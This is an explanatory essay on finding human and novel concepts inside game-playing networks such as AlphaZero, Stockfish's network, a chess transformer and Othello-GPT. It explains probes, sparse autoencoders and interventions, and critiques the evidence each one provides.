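# Finding human concepts and new ones inside game-playing and scientific models

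## What it means to find a concept inside a trained network

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. A network turns an input, such as a chess position, into an output, such as a move, by computing many thousands of intermediate numbers, and researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Much of this work concerns language models, but a smaller part concerns networks that outperform people at one well-defined task. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and plays all three at a superhuman level. Other networks predict protein, physical or medical data better than experts can. Such a network may have learned things that experts already know as well as things that no person knows. If researchers could extract this new knowledge, people might learn it.

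Chess is a convenient starting point because AlphaZero never saw a human game. Image classifiers and language models learn from material that people made, so any human concepts found in them could have come from the data. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason for searching AlphaZero's network for concepts familiar to chess players, and reports finding many of them. The study also clearly illustrates the basic methods for finding concepts in a network.

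### Layers and activations

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear step (such as replacing negative numbers with zero), and passes the new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation.

In AlphaZero, the input list describes the board. Twelve 8 × 8 grids mark where each side's king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand, with a 1 where the piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. Further grids hold castling rights, move counts and the preceding few positions. Twenty blocks of layers then transform this description. Each block outputs 8 × 8 × 256, or 16,384, numbers, according to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a longer early version of the same study. Two final parts of the network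 convert the last activation into a probability for each move and a forecast of the game's outcome. During play, a search procedure runs the network repeatedly, but the probing work does not examine the search.

Training adjusts a network's weights until its moves or forecasts improve. Nobody designs the numbers it computes between input and output, and none of them is labeled "king safety". Whether they contain something equivalent to king safety anyway depends partly on what one means by a concept.

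### Three definitions of a concept

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is identifiable across different contexts and need not have a natural description in human language. This general definition is reasonable, but it gives no method for finding a concept, and researchers have used three more specific definitions.

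The most concrete definition treats a concept as a function, written by a person, that takes a position and returns a number. In McGrath and colleagues' example, the bishop pair, the function returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other functions return a count, such as the difference in pawns, or a graded judgement, such as the mobility score in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written evaluation rules. The team used Stockfish's components and wrote 116 more functions. A computer can then label any number of positions without human help. However, this method can only find concepts that somebody already had. Graded concepts also reflect the programmer's opinions. Stockfish's threat function assigns each threat a value, so a network that detects the same threats but values them differently can appear to lack the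 concept.

Other researchers locate the concept inside the network, as a direction in a layer's activations. An activation with two entries can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and the same arithmetic applies to one with 16,384 entries, which is a point in a space of 16,384 dimensions. A direction in that space is also a list of 16,384 numbers, called a concept vector when it represents one concept. To measure how far an activation points along the concept vector, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. For the activation (2, 1) and the concept vector (0.6, 0.8), the result is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

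This definition uses directions rather than single entries ("neurons") because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things at once. One suspected cause is that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. Many successful probes support the assumption that directions work better, as do experiments in which adding a direction to an activation changed a model's behaviour as expected. But there are counterexamples, and Barez and colleagues treat the assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. A direction need not match any human idea, so the definition also suits the search for new concepts. However, fitting the definition guarantees very little, since a space of 16,384 dimensions has infinitely many directions and most of them presumably mean nothing.

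Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept more strictly, as a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass on to another. It counts as knowledge because it helps to solve a task, and as a unit because it leaves out whatever is irrelevant. Someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can find beaks on birds they have never seen. Schut and colleagues still write each concept as a vector with few nonzero entries, but they keep it only if examples of it make a pupil better at unseen positions. They taught concepts first to a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero and later to four grandmasters.

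The choice of definition affects what a study can discover. A study that defines a concept as a written function cannot find a new one. If a concept is defined as a direction, a study can find new ones, but they can be worthless. Requiring that a concept be teachable removes worthless directions, though it may also remove real ones that are hard to teach.

### The linear probe

A linear probe connects a written function to a direction. Suppose the question is whether block 10 of AlphaZero encodes "this side has two bishops". A researcher collects positions from human games and lets the function label each one with c = 1 or c = 0. The researcher then runs the trained network on every position and records the activation z at block 10. Next comes a weighted sum, fitted to predict the labels from the activations:

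g(z) = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b)

The w's are weights and b is a constant. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that one can read g(z) as the probability of a yes; for graded concepts it drops out. Fitting means choosing the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₆₃₈₄|)

The first part is the prediction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute value of each weight, so a weight stays at zero unless changing it lowers the error by more than it raises the penalty. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 16,384 weights and at most 100,000 training positions, a probe without a penalty could easily fit chance patterns in the sample. Training the probe does not change the network's own weights. The fitted list w is a concept vector for the bishop pair.

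Researchers then test the probe on positions it did not see during fitting. Half contain the bishop pair and half do not, so guessing yields 50% accuracy. McGrath and colleagues rescale accuracy with the formula score = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A probe that gets 27,000 of 30,000 test positions right has 90% accuracy and a score of 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The halves must be balanced because, if only one position in ten had the bishop pair, a probe that always predicted "no" would also reach 90%. For graded concepts the usual score is r², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A score of 0 then means the probe does no better than guessing the average, and 1 means its predictions are perfect.

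The sparsity penalty can also make a probe understate what a network represents. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network that marks a capturable enemy queen on whichever square it stands. A sparse probe may keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often captured, and so score below 1 even though the network contains all the information.

### The sparse autoencoder

A probe can only find what someone thought of looking for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works from activations without any labels. It is a second, small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation z into a much longer list f of feature strengths, typically with f = max(0, Wz + a), and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list as ẑ = Df. Here W, a and D are numbers that training adjusts so as to minimise

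‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

averaged over many inputs. The reconstruction term ‖z − ẑ‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The sparsity term is again an L1 penalty, but it now falls on the feature strengths for each input, where the probe's penalty fell on the fitted weights. The result is a large dictionary of which any one input needs only a few entries. At four features per activation entry, AlphaZero's 16,384 numbers would get a dictionary of 65,536.

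Each column of D is a feature, a direction in the activations that the method finds before anyone gives it a meaning. Training usually keeps each column at length one. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every strength and lengthening the columns to compensate. Even with this constraint, the L1 term tends to make strengths too small when a feature is clearly present, so some newer versions drop the term and keep only the k strongest features for each input.

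After a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has learned its features, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that produce the largest values of a feature and proposes a label for it. The label is a guess based on those examples. SAEs also have other problems, such as learning different features in different training runs.

### Interventions

Neither a probe nor an SAE shows by itself that the network does anything with what the method has found. For that, researchers change an activation on purpose and watch the output. To erase a concept with vector w, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

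z′ = z − (z·w / ‖w‖²) w

In the two-number example, where z = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the product z·w is 2 and ‖w‖² is 1, so the new activation is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Its product with w is zero, so a probe along w would find nothing. If the network's moves now get worse in positions where the bishop pair matters, the erased information contributed to its choice of moves. In the reverse test, called patching, researchers take the component along w from a position with the bishop pair, insert it into the activation for a position without one, and check whether the output shifts in the expected direction.

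McGrath and colleagues explain why changing the board often fails to isolate a single concept in chess. If a queen is pinned to its king, for example, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check and changes several other concepts too. Changing the activation instead avoids that problem but creates others. The altered activation may be unlike anything a real position produces, so the later layers may compute nonsense. Erasing one concept can damage related ones. An unchanged output is also ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

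### What a good probe score leaves open

AlphaZero's input already contains the information needed to detect the bishop pair, so a score of 0.8 for that concept is not by itself a discovery about the network. The input includes a grid that marks the squares of this side's bishops. A handwritten probe can give each of the grid's 64 entries a weight of 1 and answer yes if the sum exceeds 1.5. This probe is always right, except in the rare game where a pawn promotes to a second bishop on the same colour of square. A score of 0.8 in the middle of the network would then be lower than the score from the input alone.

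A network can lose or rearrange information about its input, but it cannot create any. An encrypted photograph contains everything the original does, yet nobody can see the picture. A layer can put a fact into a form that a weighted sum can read, and a rise in a linear probe's score measures this change. The first baseline is therefore a probe on the raw input. The second is a probe on an untrained network with random weights, because such a network stretches the board description into a longer list, which alone can make facts easier to read off. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) cites several studies in which probes recovered significant information from random networks. Only the margin over both baselines reflects what the network learned.

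A second worry is that a flexible enough probe can memorise its training examples or compute the concept itself, so its accuracy may not show that the network represents the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for language models. They gave each word type an arbitrary label, so that only a probe that memorised words could succeed, and subtracted the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on the real one. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes had a larger difference than multilayer probes of similar accuracy. However, the check does not fully isolate the probe's contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reran the control task on a randomly initialised language model and found that accuracy dropped substantially, so success on arbitrary labels depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

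McGrath and colleagues used random labels as their third baseline, and the score was zero everywhere. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the probes were not too flexible. Hewitt and Liang assigned arbitrary labels to words, which recur in the test set, so a probe can score well by memorising them. When labels are drawn afresh for each chess position, memorising them doesn't help on new positions, so any probe, however flexible, should score about zero. In the chess study, the linear form and the L1 penalty are better protection against a probe that learns the concept itself instead of reading it from the network.

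The baselines do not test whether the network uses the information it encodes. Belinkov describes an experiment in which models learned a task from data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property could not help with the task, but probes could still read it from the models. A probe may also detect something correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself. Positions with both bishops tend to have more pieces on the board, and a probe that partly tracks the piece count will do well on new positions because the correlation holds there too. Only interventions provide evidence about these problems, and they have the weaknesses already described.

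A failed probe does little to prove that a network lacks a concept. In its review of the method, *Excess Separability* (2026) states the consensus that a low score shows only that a property is not linearly readable at the chosen point in the network.

### Presence, use, novelty and transfer

Claims about concepts in networks come in four strengths, which are easy to confuse. A concept is present if one can read it from the network's activations more accurately than baselines can explain. The network uses the concept if its output depends on it. The concept is novel if people did not already have it, and it has transferred if people have learned to apply it.

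A hypothetical network predicts apple trees' autumn harvests from photographs taken in spring. A probe on a middle layer can detect whether a photograph was taken in the morning or the afternoon. When researchers erase the direction the probe found, the forecasts stay the same, so the time of day is present but, as far as anyone can tell, unused. Erasing the direction for blossom density makes the forecasts much less accurate, so the network uses blossom, but this concept is not novel because growers have always looked at blossom. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) then finds a feature that responds to some pattern in the young twigs. Erasing it makes the forecasts worse, and neither growers nor textbooks have anything like it, so the concept is both used and novel. Growers then study fifty photographs in which the feature is strong, but they judge new trees no better than before, so the concept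 has not transferred. To show transfer, they would have to improve on trees they had not seen, and improve more than colleagues who had studied fifty ordinary photographs labelled with the actual harvests.

Schut and colleagues describe novelty with two sets, M for what the machine knows and H for what humans know. Their overlap, M∩H, contains the concepts both know. H−M is what only humans know, and M−H is machine-unique knowledge. Probes for concepts that people have written as functions can only find members of M∩H. A failed probe is weak evidence that the concept belongs in H−M.

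Establishing that something belongs in M−H is much harder, because nobody has a list of everything humans know (H), and a grandmaster's H differs from a club player's. Schut and colleagues used a collection of grandmaster games as a substitute, which covers what strong players have done but perhaps not everything they understand. Verbal descriptions don't help much either. As they point out, any description will resemble existing ideas because its words come from those ideas. An SAE feature that nobody recognises might be new knowledge, but it might equally be an artefact or a familiar idea that the person labelling it missed.

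Their best-known candidate for M−H is move 37 from the second game between AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised Lee and the commentators. But a move is an output, so a player can copy it without having the idea needed to find the next such move.

### What would count as legible

An idea from a network is legible when someone has stated or taught it so that a person can recognise it, say when it applies and use it in new cases. The bishop pair, for example, meets this standard. A club player can see it on the board, explain that it is worth more when few pawns block the diagonals, and play for it in a position that no book covers.

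*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, proposes a related test. If people can predict which concepts an input will activate, and predict the output from those concepts, they can simulate the model and in that sense understand it. This is a demanding test of whether an explanation fits the model, but it does not measure whether people can do anything without the model, which is a large part of the point of expertise in chess or medicine.

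By this standard, the twig pattern is legible only if growers can find it themselves and judge trees by it. A high probe score or an SAE feature labeled "twig pattern" is not enough. Growers might also get better at judging trees without being able to say what they now look for, as happens with many human skills. That would be real transfer, but the idea would be only partly legible, because nobody could write it down for the next grower or work out in which orchards it stops being true.

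## AlphaZero and the chess concepts people already had

McGrath and colleagues wanted to know how much ordinary chess knowledge a network would learn without being taught any. AlphaZero's network starts from random weights, so they could also see when concepts appeared by keeping copies of the network from different stages of training ("checkpoints") and probing each one. Co-author Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, judged the games that some of these checkpoints played.

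### How the network learned chess

At the start, the network gives every first move about the same probability. AlphaZero plays against itself using the network and Monte Carlo tree search. The search tries out many continuations from a position, uses the network to assess the positions it reaches, and produces its own move probabilities. The search's probabilities are usually better than the network's because they take the opponent's replies into account. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the search's, and its forecast of the game's result closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next searches better, which gives the network better targets.

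McGrath and colleagues ran this training for a million steps. Each step used 4,096 positions from a store of the latest million self-play positions, with at most 30 from any one game. Every 1,000 steps, the updated network replaced the one playing the games. The procedure doesn't reward human-like play, but it teaches the network some of what the search found by looking ahead, so a trained network can anticipate a few things without searching.

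The way the 20 blocks connect also matters for what probes can find. Each block computes a correction to the activation it receives and adds it on:

z(next) = z + f(z)

Whatever one block adds to the activation therefore stays there by default. It becomes unreadable only if later blocks cancel it or add so much else along the same directions that a probe can't separate the two.

### A probe for every concept, layer and checkpoint

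Stockfish 8 judges a position by adding up scores for named aspects of it. Material is the value of the pieces, and imbalance gives bonuses for combinations such as two bishops. Mobility depends on how many safe squares the pieces can reach. Stockfish also scores space, king safety and threats. The team also wrote 116 functions of its own, some of which test simpler facts, such as whether the side to move is in check, whether it can capture the enemy queen, and whether one of its pawns is pinned to its king.

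Few fields have functions like these. *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a short post on the Alignment Forum, welcomes the study but raises the concern that the approach may be hard to extend to fuzzier domains, where nobody can write reliable code for the concepts.

The team took the positions from 100,000 games picked at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games. After removing duplicates, they drew 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 for testing for each graded concept. Some yes-or-no concepts are rare, so balancing their examples left smaller training sets, the smallest with 50,363 positions.

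They then fitted a separate probe for every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint. Each concept's scores form a surface over a grid of network depth and training steps. The team calls this a what-when-where plot, because it shows what the network learned, when in training, and where in the network. The raw-input baseline is the edge of the grid at layer 0, and the random-network baseline is the edge at step 0. If the network learned a concept, the surface should be low along both edges and rise away from them.

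### What appeared, and in what order

In many of the plots, scores stay low in every block until about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training, and then climb quickly. Within a trained network, they rise over the early blocks and typically level off after about block 10. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network has finished computing these concepts about halfway through its blocks, and that the remaining blocks either select a move or compute things not on the list.

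There is at least one exception. The score for "the opponent could checkmate in one move" keeps rising through the whole network. Detecting this threat requires looking one move ahead, so some of the late processing concerns things any chess player would recognise.

To get closer to whether the network uses these concepts, the team tried to reproduce the network's forecast of the result, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, from human concepts alone:

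v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The c's are the values of the concepts in a position, the w's and b are fitted numbers, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1, as the last step of the network's own forecast does. In the simplest version, the c's are the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose the fit gave a pawn a weight of 0.2 and a rook a weight of 1.0, with b = 0. A player who was a rook ahead would get a forecast of tanh(1.0) ≈ 0.76, and a rook would be worth 1.0 / 0.2 = 5 pawns. In the real fits, the ratios had settled after 128,000 steps close to the conventional values of 3 pawns for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

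The second version used six Stockfish scores, scaled so that their weights could be compared. Material and space were the first to get weights clearly different from zero, after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but their weights grew substantially only from 32,000 steps onwards, when the probe scores also began to rise quickly. Imbalance got a small weight at 32,000 steps, which quickly fell back to about zero.

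This is better evidence about the network's judgement than a probe score because it concerns the output, but it is still a correlation. A positive weight for king safety means that the forecast tends to rise with Stockfish's king-safety score when the other five scores stay the same. That could happen because the network computes king safety, or because it computes something else that usually accompanies a safe king.

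### What Kramnik saw

Kramnik gave his assessment before seeing the other results. He looked at games from 100-game matches between successive checkpoints, taken at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps.

The 32,000-step network won all 100 games against the 16,000-step one. Kramnik thought that the weaker network had only a crude understanding of what the pieces were worth, so it entered bad exchanges and lost material. The 64,000-step network then beat the 32,000-step network 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss. Here he saw the main difference in king safety. The 32,000-step network underestimated attacks on its own king and overestimated its own attacks, although its opponent also seemed somewhat stronger in every other respect. King safety came up again in the last match. The 128,000-step network could judge which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended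 well and won with the extra material. (The published result of this match is 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which adds up to only 80 games.)

So Kramnik and the regression agree that material came first and king safety later. I would give this agreement moderate weight.

 

The grandmaster's description counts as evidence because he looked at games, while the regression used forecasts. But a grandmaster who describes games in words will use the concepts that grandmasters already have, so this method could not have found a difference between the checkpoints that has no name.

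### Different routes to strong play

The network's opening play changed in the same period. For about 25,000 training steps it treated the possible first moves almost alike, then it quickly adopted 1. e4 and 1. d4. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability it gave to four standard replies to 1. e4 rose from 20% to 80%. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the network needed concepts such as material and mobility before it could recognise good openings. The timing fits this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis.

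Unlike human players, though, AlphaZero narrowed its choice of first moves as it learned. The variety in those moves fell from 4.32 bits at the start of training, equivalent to 20 equally likely moves, to 2.86 bits at the end, or about seven. In human games, the variety rose from only 0.33 bits in recorded games from 1400 to 1800, when nearly everyone opened with 1. e4, to 1.87 bits in top-level play by the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the human games are mostly by relatively expert players, while AlphaZero's include those it played as a beginner.

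Separate training runs of AlphaZero also disagree with each other. The Ruy Lopez is an opening that begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. Black's two main replies are 3...a6 and 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence, which Kramnik championed at the top level. Many players today consider them equally good. Four fully trained networks gave them these probabilities:

| Training run | 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 |
|---|---|---|
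| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Each network strongly prefers one of the two replies, and the networks are evenly split between them. McGrath and colleagues reasonably take this as support for the view that neither reply gives a decisive advantage. The split also shows that learning from a single network is risky. A player who studied only the second run might conclude that 3...a6 is a mistake, when the preference for the other reply is an accident of that run.

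### Where AlphaZero and Stockfish part ways

Some human concepts became harder to find as AlphaZero improved. The probe for Stockfish's threats score improved for a while during training, then got worse as the network grew stronger. Stockfish's material score also became harder to read from the late blocks after about 100,000 training steps. Imbalance is readable in early blocks of the trained network but not in the last one.

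Part of the explanation could be that Stockfish's functions have value judgments built into them. As AlphaZero develops its own valuation of threats, its activations will match Stockfish's valuation less well, even if it detects every threat that Stockfish does.

The largest probe errors support this kind of explanation. The probe for Stockfish's total score was most accurate at block 10 after a million steps, and the team examined the worst 0.05% of its errors there, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Such positions occur in the middle of a queen trade, when Black has just taken White's queen and White is about to take back. A function that scores the pieces on the board at that moment puts Black a queen ahead. The probe's estimate, drawn from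 the network's activations, is closer to what the position will be worth one move later.

McGrath and colleagues think this difference comes from how the two engines search. Stockfish searches deeper during an exchange, so its evaluation function doesn't need to be accurate halfway through one. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle, so its network has to account for the recapture. If they are right, these errors reflect Stockfish's function more than AlphaZero's network. The network had information that the function lacked, but it is information every club player also has.

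The team also searched for concepts without labels, using non-negative matrix factorisation. This method approximates a large table of activations as the product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers, so that each activation becomes a sum of recurring patterns, called factors. As with a sparse autoencoder, a person then looks at the positions and squares where a factor is strong and tries to name it. People could make sense of several factors, but not most of those in the later layers, and the team wrote that understanding these layers would need new techniques. An unexplained factor could be new knowledge, or it could be an intermediate step in choosing a move. Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero for new concepts with a different method.

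### Stockfish's network against Stockfish's rules

If Stockfish's hand-written functions are a poor measure, the problem should show up in Stockfish too. Since version 12, the engine has been able to replace its hand-written evaluation with a neural network, which makes it play much better. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) compared the two evaluations in version 14.1. This network has only a few layers and evaluates positions without proposing moves.

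A weighted sum of the 13 hand-written concepts, fitted to the network's evaluations of 100,000 positions, explained less than half of their variation. Each concept's Shapley value estimates its contribution as the average increase in r² from adding the concept, taken over all combinations of the other concepts. Material contributed most to both the rule-based evaluation (0.573) and the network's (0.412). King safety contributed 0.086 to the rule-based evaluation but only 0.019 to the network's. Passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop from advancing, contributed slightly more to the network's evaluation than to the rule-based one.

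The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. Shapley values should add up to the r² of the full weighted sum. Those for the rules add up to 1, as they should, but those for the network add up to about 0.75, which conflicts with "less than half". Even if 0.75 is correct, the best weighting of the 13 concepts leaves about a quarter of the variation in the network's evaluations unexplained.

Probes showed that the network builds up some of the concepts. Every concept was easier to read after the first hidden layer than from the input. The probe score rose more than fourfold for "winnable", which scales down the evaluation in endgames known to be hard to win, but it hardly rose for space. King safety and threats generally matched poorly.

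To find out why, Pálsson and Björnsson examined by hand positions where the rules gave one side a clear advantage and the network gave it to the other. The network was usually better at judging threats that take several moves to carry out, such as forks, mating attacks and pawns on their way to promotion. The rules often exaggerated the danger of an immediate attack on the king by a rook or queen, while the network was more realistic.

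So the network handles king safety well, but the function called "king safety" describes it badly. Someone who saw only the probe score could easily have concluded that the network takes little account of king safety. The fading of "threats" in AlphaZero might have a similar cause. Stockfish's search already goes deeper during exchanges, and its network is never trained to choose moves, yet the network still detects some threats without searching. This kind of foresight is therefore less likely to depend on AlphaZero's particular search and training methods.

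### Human concepts fading in a chess transformer

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) drew a much stronger conclusion from a different kind of network. They studied a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 18 layers and 270 million weights. It reads a position as a string of characters followed by a move, and plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search.

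The team probed for six strategic concepts, using positions from a test collection that experts had sorted by theme. To test whether the transformer had merely memorised common patterns, they also compiled 240 positions, 40 for each concept, from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the back-rank pieces so that memorised openings don't help. Players rated above 2200 annotated these positions. The transformer plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level.

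The table gives the accuracy of two of their three probes. The linear probe is a sparse concept vector much like those in the AlphaZero study, and the neural probe is a small network. Both were trained on ordinary chess positions.

| Concept | Linear probe, ordinary chess | Linear probe, Chess960 | Neural probe, ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 66.8% |
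| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 62.3% |
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 63.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 59.8% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 57.2% |

Lomasov and colleagues fitted probes at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. In the early layers, the linear probe was right about 80–85% of the time for well-defined concepts. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, not far above guessing. They conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do, that the deep layers are "alien", and that a model becomes less human-like as it gets better at chess.

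The Chess960 results do not add much to this case. The text describes drops of 10–20%, but the paper's figures show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the three probes. With 40 examples of each concept, one position changes the share of examples that a probe recognises by 2.5 points. Also, a probe usually does worse on positions unlike those it was fitted on, whatever the model has understood.

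The claim about getting better at chess also goes beyond the experiment, which examined one finished model. Layer 2 of that model can't stand in for a weaker player. Testing whether a model becomes less human-like as it improves requires comparing checkpoints from its training. McGrath and colleagues did this and found both gains and losses.

A more basic problem is that a probe on an early layer can guess some labels from the move alone. Two of the three probes, including the linear probe in the table, use only the activation at the move's place in the string, and at the start of the network that activation encodes little except which move it is. If the move is a pawn advance on the a-file, that is enough to guess the label "advancing the a, b or c pawns". This may partly explain the high accuracy at layer 2, and accuracy may decline later partly because the layers have mixed the move with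 information about the rest of the board. A probe on the raw input would show how large the effect is, but the paper reports neither that nor a probe on an untrained network.

### Alien, nonlinear or no longer needed

Some human concepts also fade in AlphaZero's late blocks, so the fading probably isn't just a result of how Lomasov and colleagues built their probes. McGrath and colleagues offered two explanations in a longer early version of their study, and neither involves anything foreign to human thinking. The network may still encode the concept in a nonlinear form, or it may have used the concept and then discarded it.

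When a concept is encoded nonlinearly, the information is present but no weighted sum can recover it. Suppose a concept is present when exactly one of two entries is 1, so it is present for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and absent for (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of two weights and a threshold classifies all four cases correctly, but a small network can.

Nonlinear storage remains possible in both networks. The transformer study's neural probe is nonlinear and did worse than the linear probes at every concept, but it is a poor test for nonlinear storage. It forms one weighted mixture of the activations at all 79 places in the string, replaces negative numbers with zero, and takes a weighted sum of the result. If it gave weight only to the move's place and its constants kept every number from being negative, it would make the same predictions as a linear probe. Since it can match the linear probes, its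 lower scores suggest that it was fitted poorly, perhaps because of the penalty on its weights or the small number of positions. It would also fail on the example with two entries, because it never combines different entries before the final sum.

The idea that networks discard a concept after using it has more support. AlphaZero's last block feeds only the move probabilities and the forecast, and training does not reward keeping intermediate results that are no longer needed. For example, the forecast depends heavily on material throughout training, yet Stockfish's material score becomes harder to read from the late blocks. A network that has combined material with everything else into an overall judgement no longer needs the separate count. Imbalance is a weaker example because it has almost no weight in the forecast, so the network may never have used it.

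To show that the deep layers are alien, one would need positive evidence, such as a late feature that changes the moves and that strong players cannot describe even after studying it. The unexplained factors in AlphaZero are candidates, but nobody has shown that they affect its play. Meanwhile, two studies of other chess networks give some reason to doubt that depth by itself means a departure from human thinking:

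- *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines Maia-3, a model trained to imitate human players. With all the weights fixed, raising the skill setting brought deeper layers into play. The study compares this to human players, who plan further ahead as they become more expert.
- *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) follows the moves that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, would prefer at each of its 15 layers. The extent to which these moves favoured various Stockfish concepts jumped around up to layer 5, and then held fairly steady for most concepts from layer 6 to layer 10.

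Neither study measures whether a probe can read a concept from the late layers, so they are only weak evidence against the alien reading. The best guess on present evidence is that the networks mostly combine human concepts into an overall judgement and stop representing them separately, and that crude functions and badly placed probes explain some of the apparent loss.

Better experiments could distinguish between these explanations. If the late layers store the concept nonlinearly, a well-fitted flexible probe should recover it from them. If the network has already used and discarded the concept, that probe should fail, but erasing the concept from an early layer should make the moves worse. Neither McGrath and colleagues nor Lomasov and colleagues intervened in this way, so there is good evidence that many human concepts are present in these networks but much less evidence that the networks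 use them.

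## Whether Othello-GPT and Leela Chess Zero use the concepts found in them

The best-known evidence that a game-playing network uses a concept comes from Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Unlike AlphaZero, it does not receive the board as input, so any representation of the board in its activations must be computed from the moves. Researchers can change that representation and test whether the predicted moves change.

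In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves does not directly show who holds each square.

### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained the network to predict the next move. Because strategy doesn't help predict random moves, the network does best by spreading its probability over all the legal ones. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. The network had not simply memorised games. When the team removed every game with one particular opening move from the training data, a quarter of all possible games, the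 error rate rose only to 0.02%.

The team then fitted probes that classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, not far below their 26.7% on an untrained network. A small neural network used as a probe had an error rate of only 1.7% at layer 7. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on untrained networks, so it was not computing the board state by itself.

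To test use, Li and colleagues picked a square, say one with a white disc, and looked for a small change to the activation x that would make the nonlinear probe report a black disc there. They found it by taking several steps of the form

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's output is from the edited board, and α is the step size. The derivative gives the direction in which L grows for each entry of x, so moving x the opposite way brings the probe's output closer to the edited board. Editing a single layer was not enough, because later layers also use activations from earlier in the move list, which still reflect the old board. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour. Editing five successive layers worked best.

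Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, and the rules determine the new legal moves exactly. For an edited board with N legal moves, the team took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 edited positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its predictions without the edit were scored against the same legal moves. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the averages were 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. This is very clear evidence that the network uses its internal board state, because the team knew beforehand what the output should be.

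They also used the edits to explain single predictions. They changed the network's representation of each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. A second network, trained on about 110,000 championship games, also depended on many other squares, which fits with experts choosing moves for more reasons than legality.

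### One square and two vocabularies

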